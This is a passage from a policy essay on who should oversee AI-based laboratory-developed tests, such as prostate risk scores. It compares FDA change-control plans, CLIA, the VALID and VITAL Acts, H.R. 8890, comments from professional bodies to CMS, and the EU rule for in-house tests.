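Some plans go further than Artera's and allow retraining. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The developers retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data was not used in training. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Before release, the developers also had to check that it performed no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients. A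 laboratory could run the same checks on an LDT, but no outsider would have agreed to the targets beforehand.

These plans have been rare so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of those plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers did not establish why so few companies use plans.

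One likely reason is that a company has to predict what it will want to change. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, told the federal health department that companies still have limited ability to update models or expand their uses without new submissions. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also says that a plan does not give a company "blanket permission for autonomous learning" or let it replace the model with any other it likes. Generative AI will make prediction harder. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked what should happen when a company cannot fully specify changes in advance, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

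### Drift and groups of patients

A laboratory that runs all copies of a test has an advantage over a device manufacturer because it sees every result. If scores from one hospital suddenly rise, the laboratory can compare them with scores from other hospitals. A manufacturer whose software runs on customers' computers may not see any scores unless the customers share them.

The laboratory rarely sees what happens to the patients it tests. Hospitals, insurers and cancer registries hold that information, and the laboratory usually needs agreements with them to get it. Outcomes from only some hospitals can be misleading.

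Suppose a laboratory classes 2,000 men as low-risk and the cancer later spreads in 60 of them, or 3%. The laboratory has an agreement with one university hospital, which treated 500 of these men, and the cancer spread in 10 of those 500. The laboratory would conclude that the risk was 2%, when among the other 1,500 men it was 3.3%. Suppose also that 100 of the 2,000 men are Black and that the cancer spreads in eight of them. If only 10 of the 100 went to the university hospital, the laboratory would expect to hear of about one case and would have little chance of noticing that its low-risk result was much less reliable for Black men.

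A model can also depend on the hospital in ways that nobody intended. *The New Gravity* cites a well-known pneumonia-detection model that had partly learned to recognise hospital-specific features of the images, which helped it because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. A prostate model could make the same mistake if a large cancer centre stained its slides darker and also treated more advanced cancers. Dark slides would then tend to get high scores, so a small hospital's scores would tend to rise if it switched to a darker stain. A laboratory can avoid this by staining all the tissue itself, but not if hospitals send it stained slides.

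Device rules help most with these problems before a test goes on sale, and less afterwards. The FDA's rules for prognostic cancer software require the manufacturer to report results for relevant groups of patients, so doctors can learn that Artera tested its software on few Black men. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance covers plans for detecting drift once a device is in use, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, but a draft does not bind manufacturers. The Paragon Health Institute, a health-policy think tank, says the FDA also has limited powers and resources for monitoring devices after sale.

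Hospitals can't easily fill this gap. Handler (2025) reports that Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, thinks no health system in the country can validate an algorithm once it is in use. If he is even roughly right, device manufacturers are often as short of good outcome data as laboratories are.

### Trade secrets and tests with one supplier

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *Black-Box Medicine* (2015) that companies have strong reasons to keep medical algorithms secret. In 2012 the Supreme Court made it much harder to patent a link between a measurement in a patient's body and the right treatment. A company that spends years collecting slides and outcomes may therefore have no patent on its model and rely on secrecy to stop rivals from copying it. Forcing every company to publish its weights and training data would help outsiders check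 models, but companies might then build fewer of them.

A hospital that has bought diagnostic software can often test it on its own archived cases without seeing inside the model. When only one laboratory runs a test, researchers have to send samples to the company they want to check. Testing 500 patients at $700 each would cost $350,000, and the company could refuse the order. A rival that wants to show its own score is better faces the same difficulty.

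This kind of secrecy was a problem before AI. Myriad Genetics was for years the main US laboratory testing the BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 2004 it stopped contributing its data on variants to a public database. *The next controversy in genetic testing* (Cook-Deegan, Conley and colleagues, 2013) describes how this left other laboratories with less information for interpreting rare variants. Doctors and patients later began donating copies of Myriad's reports to rebuild some of the data in public. This could work because each report names the variant and gives its interpretation. No one could rebuild an AI model from a thousand reports of its scores, or even check it without the patients' outcomes.

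Independent evaluators could test a secret model and publish only the results. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, planned a network of outside laboratories to do something similar but dropped the idea. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* lists intellectual property among the obstacles, along with political opposition and fear that large technology companies would control which products reached the market.

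UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* discusses a model that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed poorly, partly because it used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the warning adds little. Anyone with a list of the model's inputs could have spotted this weakness without seeing its weights. Such a list would be less helpful for a prostate model whose only input is an image.

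### The scholarly debate

In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017), Price argued that the usual ways of judging a medical product work badly for opaque algorithms. Reviewers cannot rely on a scientific understanding of how the algorithm works, and full clinical trials may be too slow for a model that changes often. Price wanted the FDA to regulate algorithms less before sale and more afterwards, and to share information so that hospitals, insurers and researchers could also evaluate them.

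Price's proposal depends on outsiders having something to evaluate, so it would do little for a test that only one laboratory runs unless that laboratory also had to share data.

Barbara Evans and Ellen Wright Clayton were more concerned about whether the FDA has legal authority over laboratories. In *Deadly Delay* (2020), they questioned the agency's power to stop laboratories from using their own COVID-19 tests in February 2020, when the country had very few tests. Their example shows that reviewing tests can cause deaths as well as prevent them. In 2025 Judge Jordan ruled against the FDA on the question of authority. Someone who agrees with him can still accept Price's argument that an outsider needs to evaluate opaque models, but either a different agency would have to do it or Congress would have to give the FDA the authority.

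More recent work goes further towards checking AI throughout its use. *From Bench to Bedside* proposes a "true lifecycle approach" and treats the FDA's own lifecycle policy as related but different in focus. Lifecycle oversight seems right for models that change, but outcome data are hardest to get for this kind of oversight.

### The case for leaving models to laboratories

Laboratories can reasonably answer much of this by pointing to their directors, who are usually doctors or scientists who understand the disease, the sample and the ways a test can fail, and who are personally responsible for the results. ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, argues that laboratories already have many of the skills needed to govern healthcare AI and should have a central role in doing so.

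Laboratories can also correct mistakes quickly. Suppose a model gives wrong results for 5% of patients because of a new scanner, and the laboratory runs 200 tests a week. If it retrains the model and fixes the problem in a week, about 10 patients get wrong results. If it has to wait 20 weeks for permission, about 200 do, unless it stops testing in the meantime. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA, because a manufacturer can usually fix a bug without a new application if the fix only restores the software to its authorised specification. But retraining on images from the new scanner would do more than restore that specification.

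A single site is also easier to inspect. When a company sells software to 300 hospitals, each may use a different scanner, and some may be slow to install updates. A central laboratory has one set of equipment and staff, and every customer gets a correction on the same day. The laboratory may also be able to rescore old slides and send corrected reports.

The laboratories' best argument may be that FDA review does not expose the model's inner workings either. Reviewers mostly rely on the company's description and test results, and the public never sees the weights. Reviewers also often accept limited clinical evidence. In a study reported by RAPS (2025), clinical performance studies were available for only 55.9% of AI devices at the time of clearance. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for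 trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 2.5% of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay (2026).

These figures cover all kinds of AI devices, including many that only measure or mark something in an image and may not need a trial of patient outcomes. They still weaken any claim that FDA authorisation shows a model helps patients. ArteraAI Prostate, KidneyIntelX.dkd and Galleri all had more evidence than most.

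The laboratories' argument is weaker on independence. A director who understands the disease may still work for the company selling the score, and a laboratory that can correct a model in a week can also make it worse that quickly. Having a single site makes inspection easier, but CLIA gives inspectors little reason to look at the model. FDA reviewers may not understand the model's weights, but they can require test data from patients the model has not seen, and they do not lose money when a test fails.

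### Models that hospitals build for themselves

The closest parallel to an AI-based LDT is a model that a hospital builds and uses on its own patients, such as a program that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. The hospital does not supply the model to anyone else. Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania told the university's health-economics institute, Penn LDI, that most academic centres consider their own systems exempt from FDA oversight.

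These models get less outside scrutiny than LDTs. A warning system that uses vital signs and nurses' notes is not a laboratory test, so the hospital does not need a CLIA certificate for it, and there is usually no separate claim for an insurer to refuse. Hospitals have begun to supervise AI themselves, but many don't know all the AI tools they use. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, cites a survey in which 84% of health systems had an AI committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of their AI tools.

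Hospitals have better access to patient outcomes than most commercial laboratories. If a patient gets worse after the model gives a low score, the same hospital will often treat that patient and record what happened. A hospital could detect drift much sooner than a company that scores slides sent by mail, if someone is responsible for checking.

Weissman and his co-authors suggest using CLIA as a model for overseeing hospital AI. This would improve oversight of software that currently gets no outside inspection, since CLIA at least requires validation records, trained staff and a named director. But copying CLIA unchanged would also copy its gaps, including the lack of a clear requirement for clinical validity.

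Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, made a related proposal in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. He wants Congress to create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

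The middle position makes sense because the FDA's system is poorly suited to these hospitals. Even a hospital that could afford the first submission would struggle to get permission each time it improved its model, which might be every few months.

It is difficult to decide when a model stops being the hospital's own. An academic centre may share a model with an affiliated clinic, then with other hospitals in its network, and eventually license it to a company. KidneyIntelX, for example, began at Mount Sinai and became a commercial test. A framework based on where developers built a model would be easy to exploit unless it also limited where others could use it. Academic standing is also a poor guarantee of quality, as the chemotherapy predictors at Duke showed.

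Gottlieb's category would overlap with LDTs when an academic hospital's laboratory uses its own model to score biopsies. It would exclude a company that runs a model in its own laboratory and sells scores nationally, even though that model may reach far more patients. UC San Diego prefers a unified approach to health AI, regardless of who develops it. That would avoid the need to separate hospitals from companies, but it could bring back the costs that Gottlieb wants to spare hospitals.

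### What the law can do after harm

The distinction between products and services also matters when patients sue over a wrong result. In many states, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while a provider of professional services is usually liable only for failing to take reasonable care. In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics* (2018), a mother sued over a laboratory's interpretation of a gene variant in her son, who had died. South Carolina's Supreme Court held that a laboratory acts as a healthcare provider when it runs a genetic test at a doctor's request to diagnose a patient's disease. The ruling mattered because the state sets stricter time limits for suing healthcare providers.

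FDA approval can make some lawsuits harder. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a manufacturer from many claims under state law. If the FDA approves Galleri, GRAIL may gain some of this protection, which it lacks while it sells the test as an LDT. The 510(k) route generally gives manufacturers much less protection.

A patient would also have trouble proving that an AI score was wrong, because cancer spreads in a few low-risk men even when the scores are accurate. The patient would have to show that the company built or tested the model carelessly, which would require the company's records. A court can order the company to hand them over, so a lawsuit might reveal more about a model than FDA review or a CLIA inspection. But judges often let companies keep such records confidential, and a settlement can end the case before anyone else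 sees them.

It may be unclear whom to sue if one company trained the model, a laboratory ran it and a doctor relied on it. In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The brief also criticises indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The association represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing the blame, but it is reasonable to hold developers responsible for faults that only they can find. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups made a similar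 case to the FDA about generative AI devices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising whether a company sells a product or a service, and it does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. In 2015 it took action against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two phone apps that claimed to assess melanoma risk from photographs of moles. The FTC alleged that the companies lacked evidence for their claims. It could take similar action against a laboratory that advertised an accuracy it could not support, but probably not against one that described a mediocre model honestly.

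The False Claims Act covers companies that knowingly bill the government for something they are not entitled to, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Arnold & Porter notes that the Justice Department is paying more attention to AI in care that Medicare pays for. Suppose a laboratory got Medicare coverage by hiding a study in which its model missed many cancers, then billed for 1,000 tests at $700 each. It could owe three times the $700,000 it billed, plus a penalty for each claim.

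The Act also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. This may be its most useful feature for AI-based tests, because an employee can know about a failed validation study that outsiders don't. Most of the rest goes to the government, so patients treated based on wrong scores would have to bring their own lawsuits to seek compensation.

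## Proposals for who should review these tests

Two kinds of proposal have competed in the United States. One would use a law written for diagnostic tests to give the FDA new powers to review laboratories' tests alongside commercial kits. The other would leave laboratories' tests to CMS and set stricter requirements for laboratories under CLIA. The European Union lets hospitals make their own tests under lighter rules, but large commercial developers cannot use those rules.

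Suppose a company sells the prostate score described earlier from its own certified laboratory. A year after launch, it retrains the model on more slides. The new version moves 40 of every 1,000 men into a different risk category, and the company believes most of these changes are improvements. The proposals differ over who outside the company, if anyone, would check the new version before doctors receive its scores.

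### The VALID Act

The VALID Act would have put kits and LDTs into one new legal category, the in vitro clinical test. Under the 2021 Senate bill, a developer would generally have needed FDA approval before selling such a test, according to The Lobby News' *S. 2209 · 117th Congress · Senate*. The bill exempted low-risk tests, tests used only for public health surveillance, and tests already on sale that met certain requirements. A 2024 summary from the office of Senator Bennet, who co-sponsored the bill, lists definitions of both analytical and clinical validity. The FDA would therefore have checked whether a test's score corresponds to patients' disease, which CLIA does not clearly require anyone to check.

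The bill's main innovation was technology certification. Senator Bennet's office describes it as a way for developers to sell tests that are not high-risk without a separate review of each one, as long as they fall within the scope the FDA has certified. New York already does something similar for laboratories that have full approval for a representative set of tests. The prostate score might have qualified, because the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate through a route for devices of low or moderate risk.

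Certification would have saved reviewers a lot of work, but it suits chemical tests better than AI. A laboratory that measures one protein well can probably measure a similar one well, but a company that has built one good model can still build a bad one with the same software if the new training data are poor. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Diagnostic Test Regulation Should Rank High on Agenda of New Congress* (2021) called the idea unproven and noted that one certificate could cover tests for purposes as different as diagnosing cancer and screening for infections. Pew, a nonprofit that favoured FDA oversight, wanted Congress to limit certification to the best developers and perhaps begin with a pilot. The argument for certification is that the FDA could not review every test individually without long delays. A pilot seems a reasonable way to find out whether the time saved justifies the risk.

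Test-kit makers supported VALID. In *Diagnostics Regulatory Reform*, their trade body, AdvaMed, calls for a single FDA framework for all test developers. Its members have an interest in this because they compete with laboratories that can skip FDA review, but patients face the same risk from a wrong result whoever made the test.

Citeline's *ACLA Rejects FDA As A 'Clinical Validity' Judge* reports that the laboratories' trade body objected to how much discretion an early draft would have given the FDA, although it agreed that Congress should design a new framework. The concern is fair, because a reviewer who demands too much evidence can keep a useful test from patients for years. But without an outside reviewer, the person who judges whether the evidence is good enough usually works for the laboratory.

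#### Why it failed in 2022

In June 2022 the Senate health committee attached VALID to a bill renewing the fees that drug and device companies pay the FDA. Congress had to renew the fees by the end of September, so this was VALID's best chance of becoming law. Congressional leaders agreed on a version of the bill without VALID, then left VALID out of the year-end spending law as well.

Academic medical centres had lobbied against VALID because of the cost of submissions, and some Republicans opposed giving the FDA more power. It is hard to know which objection mattered more, because neither chamber held a floor vote on VALID itself. In March 2023 Larry Bucshon, a Republican, and Diana DeGette, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House as the *Verifying Accurate Leading-edge IVCT Development Act of 2023*, but it did not pass. The FDA then tried to regulate LDTs under the existing device law,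 and lost in court.

### The VITAL Act

Senator Rand Paul's VITAL Act, first introduced in March 2020, would have kept LDTs solely under CLIA. The Department of Health and Human Services would have recommended updates to CLIA, but the bill did not create any new review of individual tests. The laboratory director would still have decided whether a model was good enough, and the laboratory would have paid only for its own validation and the usual certification costs.

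The bill would have settled which agency was responsible for LDTs without clearly requiring that agency to check clinical validity. Its supporters could argue that speed matters too, since Paul introduced it when laboratories were complaining that FDA rules had delayed their COVID-19 tests. Such delays are a good reason for exceptions in an emergency, but prostate cancer usually develops over years, so delaying a new version of the score by a few months would harm few men.

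Judge Jordan's 2025 ruling has since produced much the same result without legislation. A bill like VITAL would now mainly protect laboratories against another court ruling differently.

### H.R. 8890

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (H.R. 8890) in the House on 19 May 2026. The law firm Covington explains in its summary, *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act* (2026), that the bill would write Jordan's ruling into law while adding new duties for laboratories. Arnold & Porter contrasts the bill with VITAL, which the firm considers deregulatory.

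The bill is the most detailed plan so far for regulating LDTs through CLIA, but it is unlikely to pass soon. It was still in committee at the start of September, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8890 (119th) Full Analysis*. In June it had no cosponsors and no Senate companion, and Dunn was due to retire at the end of the year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026 (H.R. 8890)* (2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and another member would have to reintroduce it.

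#### Who would judge the evidence

Starting two years after enactment, the bill would bar laboratories from performing a laboratory-developed test for patient care without "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". Each laboratory would judge this itself and keep supporting evidence. The bill lists ten acceptable kinds of evidence, including clinical validation studies, peer-reviewed papers, bench studies and case histories, and one kind could be enough. It sets no minimum accuracy and does not require developers to test a model on patients from another hospital.

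A laboratory could also ask for a "supplemental affirmation" from an outside reviewer approved by the health department. The reviewer would have 60 days to decide. Approval by New York or a favourable MolDX assessment would automatically count as an affirmation. The FDA could also be a reviewer, but it would have to apply the CLIA standard instead of the device rules and could charge no more than its 510(k) fee.

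Outside review would be voluntary but would have commercial benefits. Medicare's national coverage decisions would treat a reviewer's affirmation of a test as equivalent to FDA clearance or approval, and a laboratory could use an affirmed test as a companion diagnostic. Laboratories could choose their reviewer and, if rejected, try another. If a reviewer thought a test would probably cause serious harm, it would not tell the government as long as the laboratory stopped offering the test within 10 days, and the laboratory could then apply to another reviewer.

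#### What the public and CMS would learn

The bill would require a central database of LDTs, which would make it possible to count them for the first time. Within 30 days of first using a new test on patients, a laboratory would submit the test's name, purpose, sample type and a summary of its performance. If the test had no affirmation, the laboratory would also briefly summarise the evidence of its clinical validity. Laboratories would have three years from enactment to list tests already in use, and would not need to summarise the evidence of clinical validity for them.

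CMS would run a public website for the database, but the public might not see everything laboratories submit. The bill says only that access "may include" this information, and it protects trade secrets. Laboratories would not have to submit the training data, the model's version or its accuracy in different groups of patients. Researchers could find AI-based tests only if the descriptions made the use of AI clear.

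Laboratories would also have to report harmful errors. They would have five days to report a wrong result after learning of it if it appeared to have caused a death or posed an imminent threat to public health. Errors that seemed to have caused other serious harm would go into quarterly reports. These rules would help reveal mislabelled samples and broken scanners, but they would rarely expose a poor risk model, because an individual risk score cannot be proved wrong.

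If CMS had credible evidence that a test was invalid, it could demand an explanation. The laboratory would have 45 days to answer, and CMS would have another 45 to review the answer. If the problem seemed fixable, the laboratory could have 60 more days to fix it, followed by 30 for a final decision. The whole process could take 180 days, during which a laboratory running 200 tests a week would report about 5,100 results. CMS could still use its existing power to go to court over a significant danger to the public. A laboratory that failed the review would have to stop the test and get an outside affirmation before restarting it.

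#### Digital slides and tests the FDA has already authorised

The bill would largely settle whether data-only facilities need a CLIA certificate. Its definition of a laboratory includes facilities that analyse "patient-specific digital laboratory data", and it names digital images of glass slides as an example. But data are patient-specific only when they come with information that can identify the patient, so a company that receives slide images labelled with a hospital's code numbers might argue that it is not a laboratory.

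A test could remain an LDT even if its software ran on computers outside the laboratory or it included an outsider's intellectual property, but the laboratory that developed the test would have to take responsibility for it. Device law would still apply to test protocols that a company distributes to laboratories it does not own, so a vendor that sells the same finished model to 50 hospitals would probably still need to deal with the FDA. It is less clear what would happen if a hospital built its own test around a vendor's model.

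The bill could also remove device status from some tests that the FDA has already authorised. A test would become an ordinary LDT with a permanent affirmation unless its laboratory told the FDA within 60 days that it intended to turn the test into something that still counted as a device. This seems to apply to KidneyIntelX.dkd, which only Renalytix's laboratory may run. The evidence behind the FDA's decision would still be public, but the laboratory would no longer need the FDA's approval for significant changes.

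#### Support and opposition

The American Society for Clinical Pathology welcomed the bill in *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), saying it would let laboratories continue to innovate. In an earlier letter to CMS, the College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2025) opposed reopening the CLIA statute, calling statutory changes unnecessary and warning of unintended consequences. CAP has also argued that new unfunded requirements could force community and rural laboratories to close. It preferred a risk-based FDA framework for highly complex LDTs, which would not affect most laboratories' work but could well include AI scores.

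The more basic problem with H.R. 8890 is that a company would judge the evidence for its own test. The bill would improve on the current rules by making clinically invalid tests illegal under CLIA and giving CMS a procedure for stopping them. But CMS would need credible evidence to begin a review, and for an AI score the company might hold almost all of it.

### What professional bodies told CMS

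CMS can make some changes without Congress. In its 14 September reply to the agency's 2026 request for information, the Association for Molecular Pathology asked CMS to require, in its regulations, that laboratories establish the clinical validity of every test they develop. It argued that CMS already has the authority to do so because the CLIA statute calls for standards that make tests valid and reliable.

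The society listed twelve acceptable kinds of evidence, including both clinical trials and case histories. The list overlaps heavily with the one in H.R. 8890. A critic could say that a laboratory with a weak model would always find some evidence that qualifies. But requiring a trial for every test would eliminate many tests for rare diseases, which have too few patients for trials. CMS could instead ask for stronger evidence when a test is for a common disease and guides a serious treatment decision, as the prostate score does.

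The society says that molecular laboratory professionals already confirm clinical validity. If so, the new rule would add little burden for laboratories that do this and would mainly affect any that don't. It would also give inspectors a specific requirement to enforce.

ADLM, the association for laboratory medicine, instead recommended that AI tools remain subject to the same expertise, quality systems, validation and monitoring as traditional tests (ADLM, 2026). One difficulty is that the existing standards were written mostly for chemistry and let the laboratory decide how accurate a test must be. But the recommendation did respond to a real risk that AI analyses would end up with fewer rules than ordinary tests. In a separate letter, ADLM asked CMS to withdraw its proposal to treat some of these analyses as software. ADLM argued that before allowing facilities without CLIA certificates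 to do such work, CMS should specify how they would validate their data, monitor performance and report results.

CAP thinks the current regulations are an adequate baseline and wants them to stay technology-neutral. But it warns in *CLIA’s future is on the table* (2026) that laboratories cannot properly validate or monitor an AI system if the vendor withholds essential information. This is a serious problem for hospitals that license models, and CLIA alone may not be able to solve it because its rules apply to laboratories, not their suppliers. CAP has described CLIA as a complement to FDA review of AI devices, since laboratories can check whether an authorised product works in their own setting.

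Any plan that relies on CLIA also relies on laboratory directors, and CMS may soon relax the rules on who can be one. In October 2026 it proposed to stop requiring board certification for doctoral scientists who direct high-complexity laboratories, a change that ADLM strongly opposes. Certification is an outside check on the person who approves a model, though it does not guarantee that the director understands machine learning. A month earlier, in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (2026), the physician Kaitlin Sundling had urged the public to ask for stronger laboratory rules and warned that CMS was expected to propose deregulation after the comment period.

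### The European rule for in-house tests

European law treats a test as a regulated device even if a hospital makes it for its own patients. Article 5(5) of Regulation 2017/746 then exempts such in-house tests from most of the requirements, including the CE mark that commercial tests need. The main conditions are:

- A health institution must both make and use the test, and may not transfer it to another legal entity.
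- The institution must have a suitable quality-management system and keep documents showing that the test meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- National authorities may audit the institution.
- From the end of 2030, an institution must justify using its own test if an equivalent CE-marked test is available.

According to the *EFLM Position Statement* (Cobbaert, Neumaier and colleagues, 2026), written for Europe's federation of laboratory medicine, the general requirements include clinical performance. A hospital must therefore have evidence, gathered at its own expense, that a risk score corresponds to patients' disease, but no one outside the hospital has to approve that evidence before the score is used.

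The exemption does not apply to tests made "on an industrial scale". The regulation does not define the phrase, but a company that scores slides from hospitals across a continent would have difficulty arguing that it does not operate on that scale. Selling only the results, and not the test itself, would not help much either, because Article 6 applies the device requirements to tests that a business uses to provide online diagnostic services to people in the EU. European law therefore closes much of the gap that American companies can use.

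The system resembles Gottlieb's plan for academic medical centres, since both give more freedom to institutions that treat patients. That freedom makes sense if hospitals track their patients' outcomes and errors affect only their own patients. But a small hospital's model can be worse than a company's, and the hospital may lack the staff to notice.

European laboratories have mostly complained that the rule is too strict. Cobbaert and colleagues regard the requirement to justify an in-house test as a privilege for industry. A hospital that had spent years adapting a model to its own slides might have to justify keeping it once a vendor had a certified alternative. The requirement has a purpose, because the vendor's product would usually have had an outside review, but certification doesn't show that the product would work better on that hospital's slides. The federation also says that the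 wider regulation has caused about 9,000 of some 40,000 tests to disappear. If that is right, it is a considerable loss to weigh against any gain in safety.

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rule (European Parliament, 2025). Health institutions would no longer have to justify an in-house test when an equivalent is on the market. They could also transfer a test to another institution if justified by public health, patient safety or patients' health, according to a comparison by LabMed. Both institutions would have to keep the test traceable, and the recipient would report incidents to the institution that supplied it. This reporting could be useful for an AI model because the developer would hear about failures at other hospitals.

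The European Parliament and EU member governments were still discussing the proposal in mid-2026. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, supports less paperwork and safe sharing of in-house devices. It warns, however, that simplification must not weaken safety standards or the transparency of clinical evidence.

### The retrained model under each proposal

| Proposal | Outside approval before the company uses the new version | What the company would have to do |
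|---|---|---|
| VALID, individual approval | Probably the FDA, if the change significantly affected the results | Submit evidence for the new version |
| VALID, technology certification | Probably nobody, if the model stayed within the certified scope | Follow the conditions of its certificate |
| VITAL | Nobody | Validate the model under CLIA and have the director approve it |
| H.R. 8890 | Nobody | Have evidence of clinical validity, and correct the database within 30 days of finding an entry out of date |
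| Association for Molecular Pathology | Nobody | Establish clinical validity as well as analytical validity |
| ADLM | Nobody | Meet the same validation and monitoring standards as for other tests |
| EU, company selling widely | Normally a private certification body | Have the change assessed under the device rules |
| EU, hospital using its own model | Nobody | Update its evidence and documents, which the authorities can audit |

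Almost everyone agrees that somebody should test the new version. In 2024, CAP told federal advisers that updating the machine-learning part of a system changes how its training data relate to a laboratory's own data, so the laboratory needs to verify performance again. They disagree about whether an outsider should see the results before the new version affects patients.

H.R. 8890 is particularly weak on model changes, because an affirmation would not expire and the bill has no procedure for renewing one after a change. Once the company's first version had an affirmation, CMS could use the new review procedure only if the company promoted the test for a purpose the affirmation did not support. A retrained model sold for the same purpose could therefore avoid that review even if it was less accurate than the old one. CMS might argue that the new version was a different test, or threaten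 the laboratory's certificate for violating the validity standard, but the bill doesn't make clear that either would work.

Congress could fix this by tying each affirmation to a named version of the model. To avoid a full review after each routine retraining, the outside reviewer could agree in advance on the data and accuracy targets, as the FDA does in its change control plans. The company would then have to show that the 40 men in every 1,000 who changed category were, on the whole, better classified than before.
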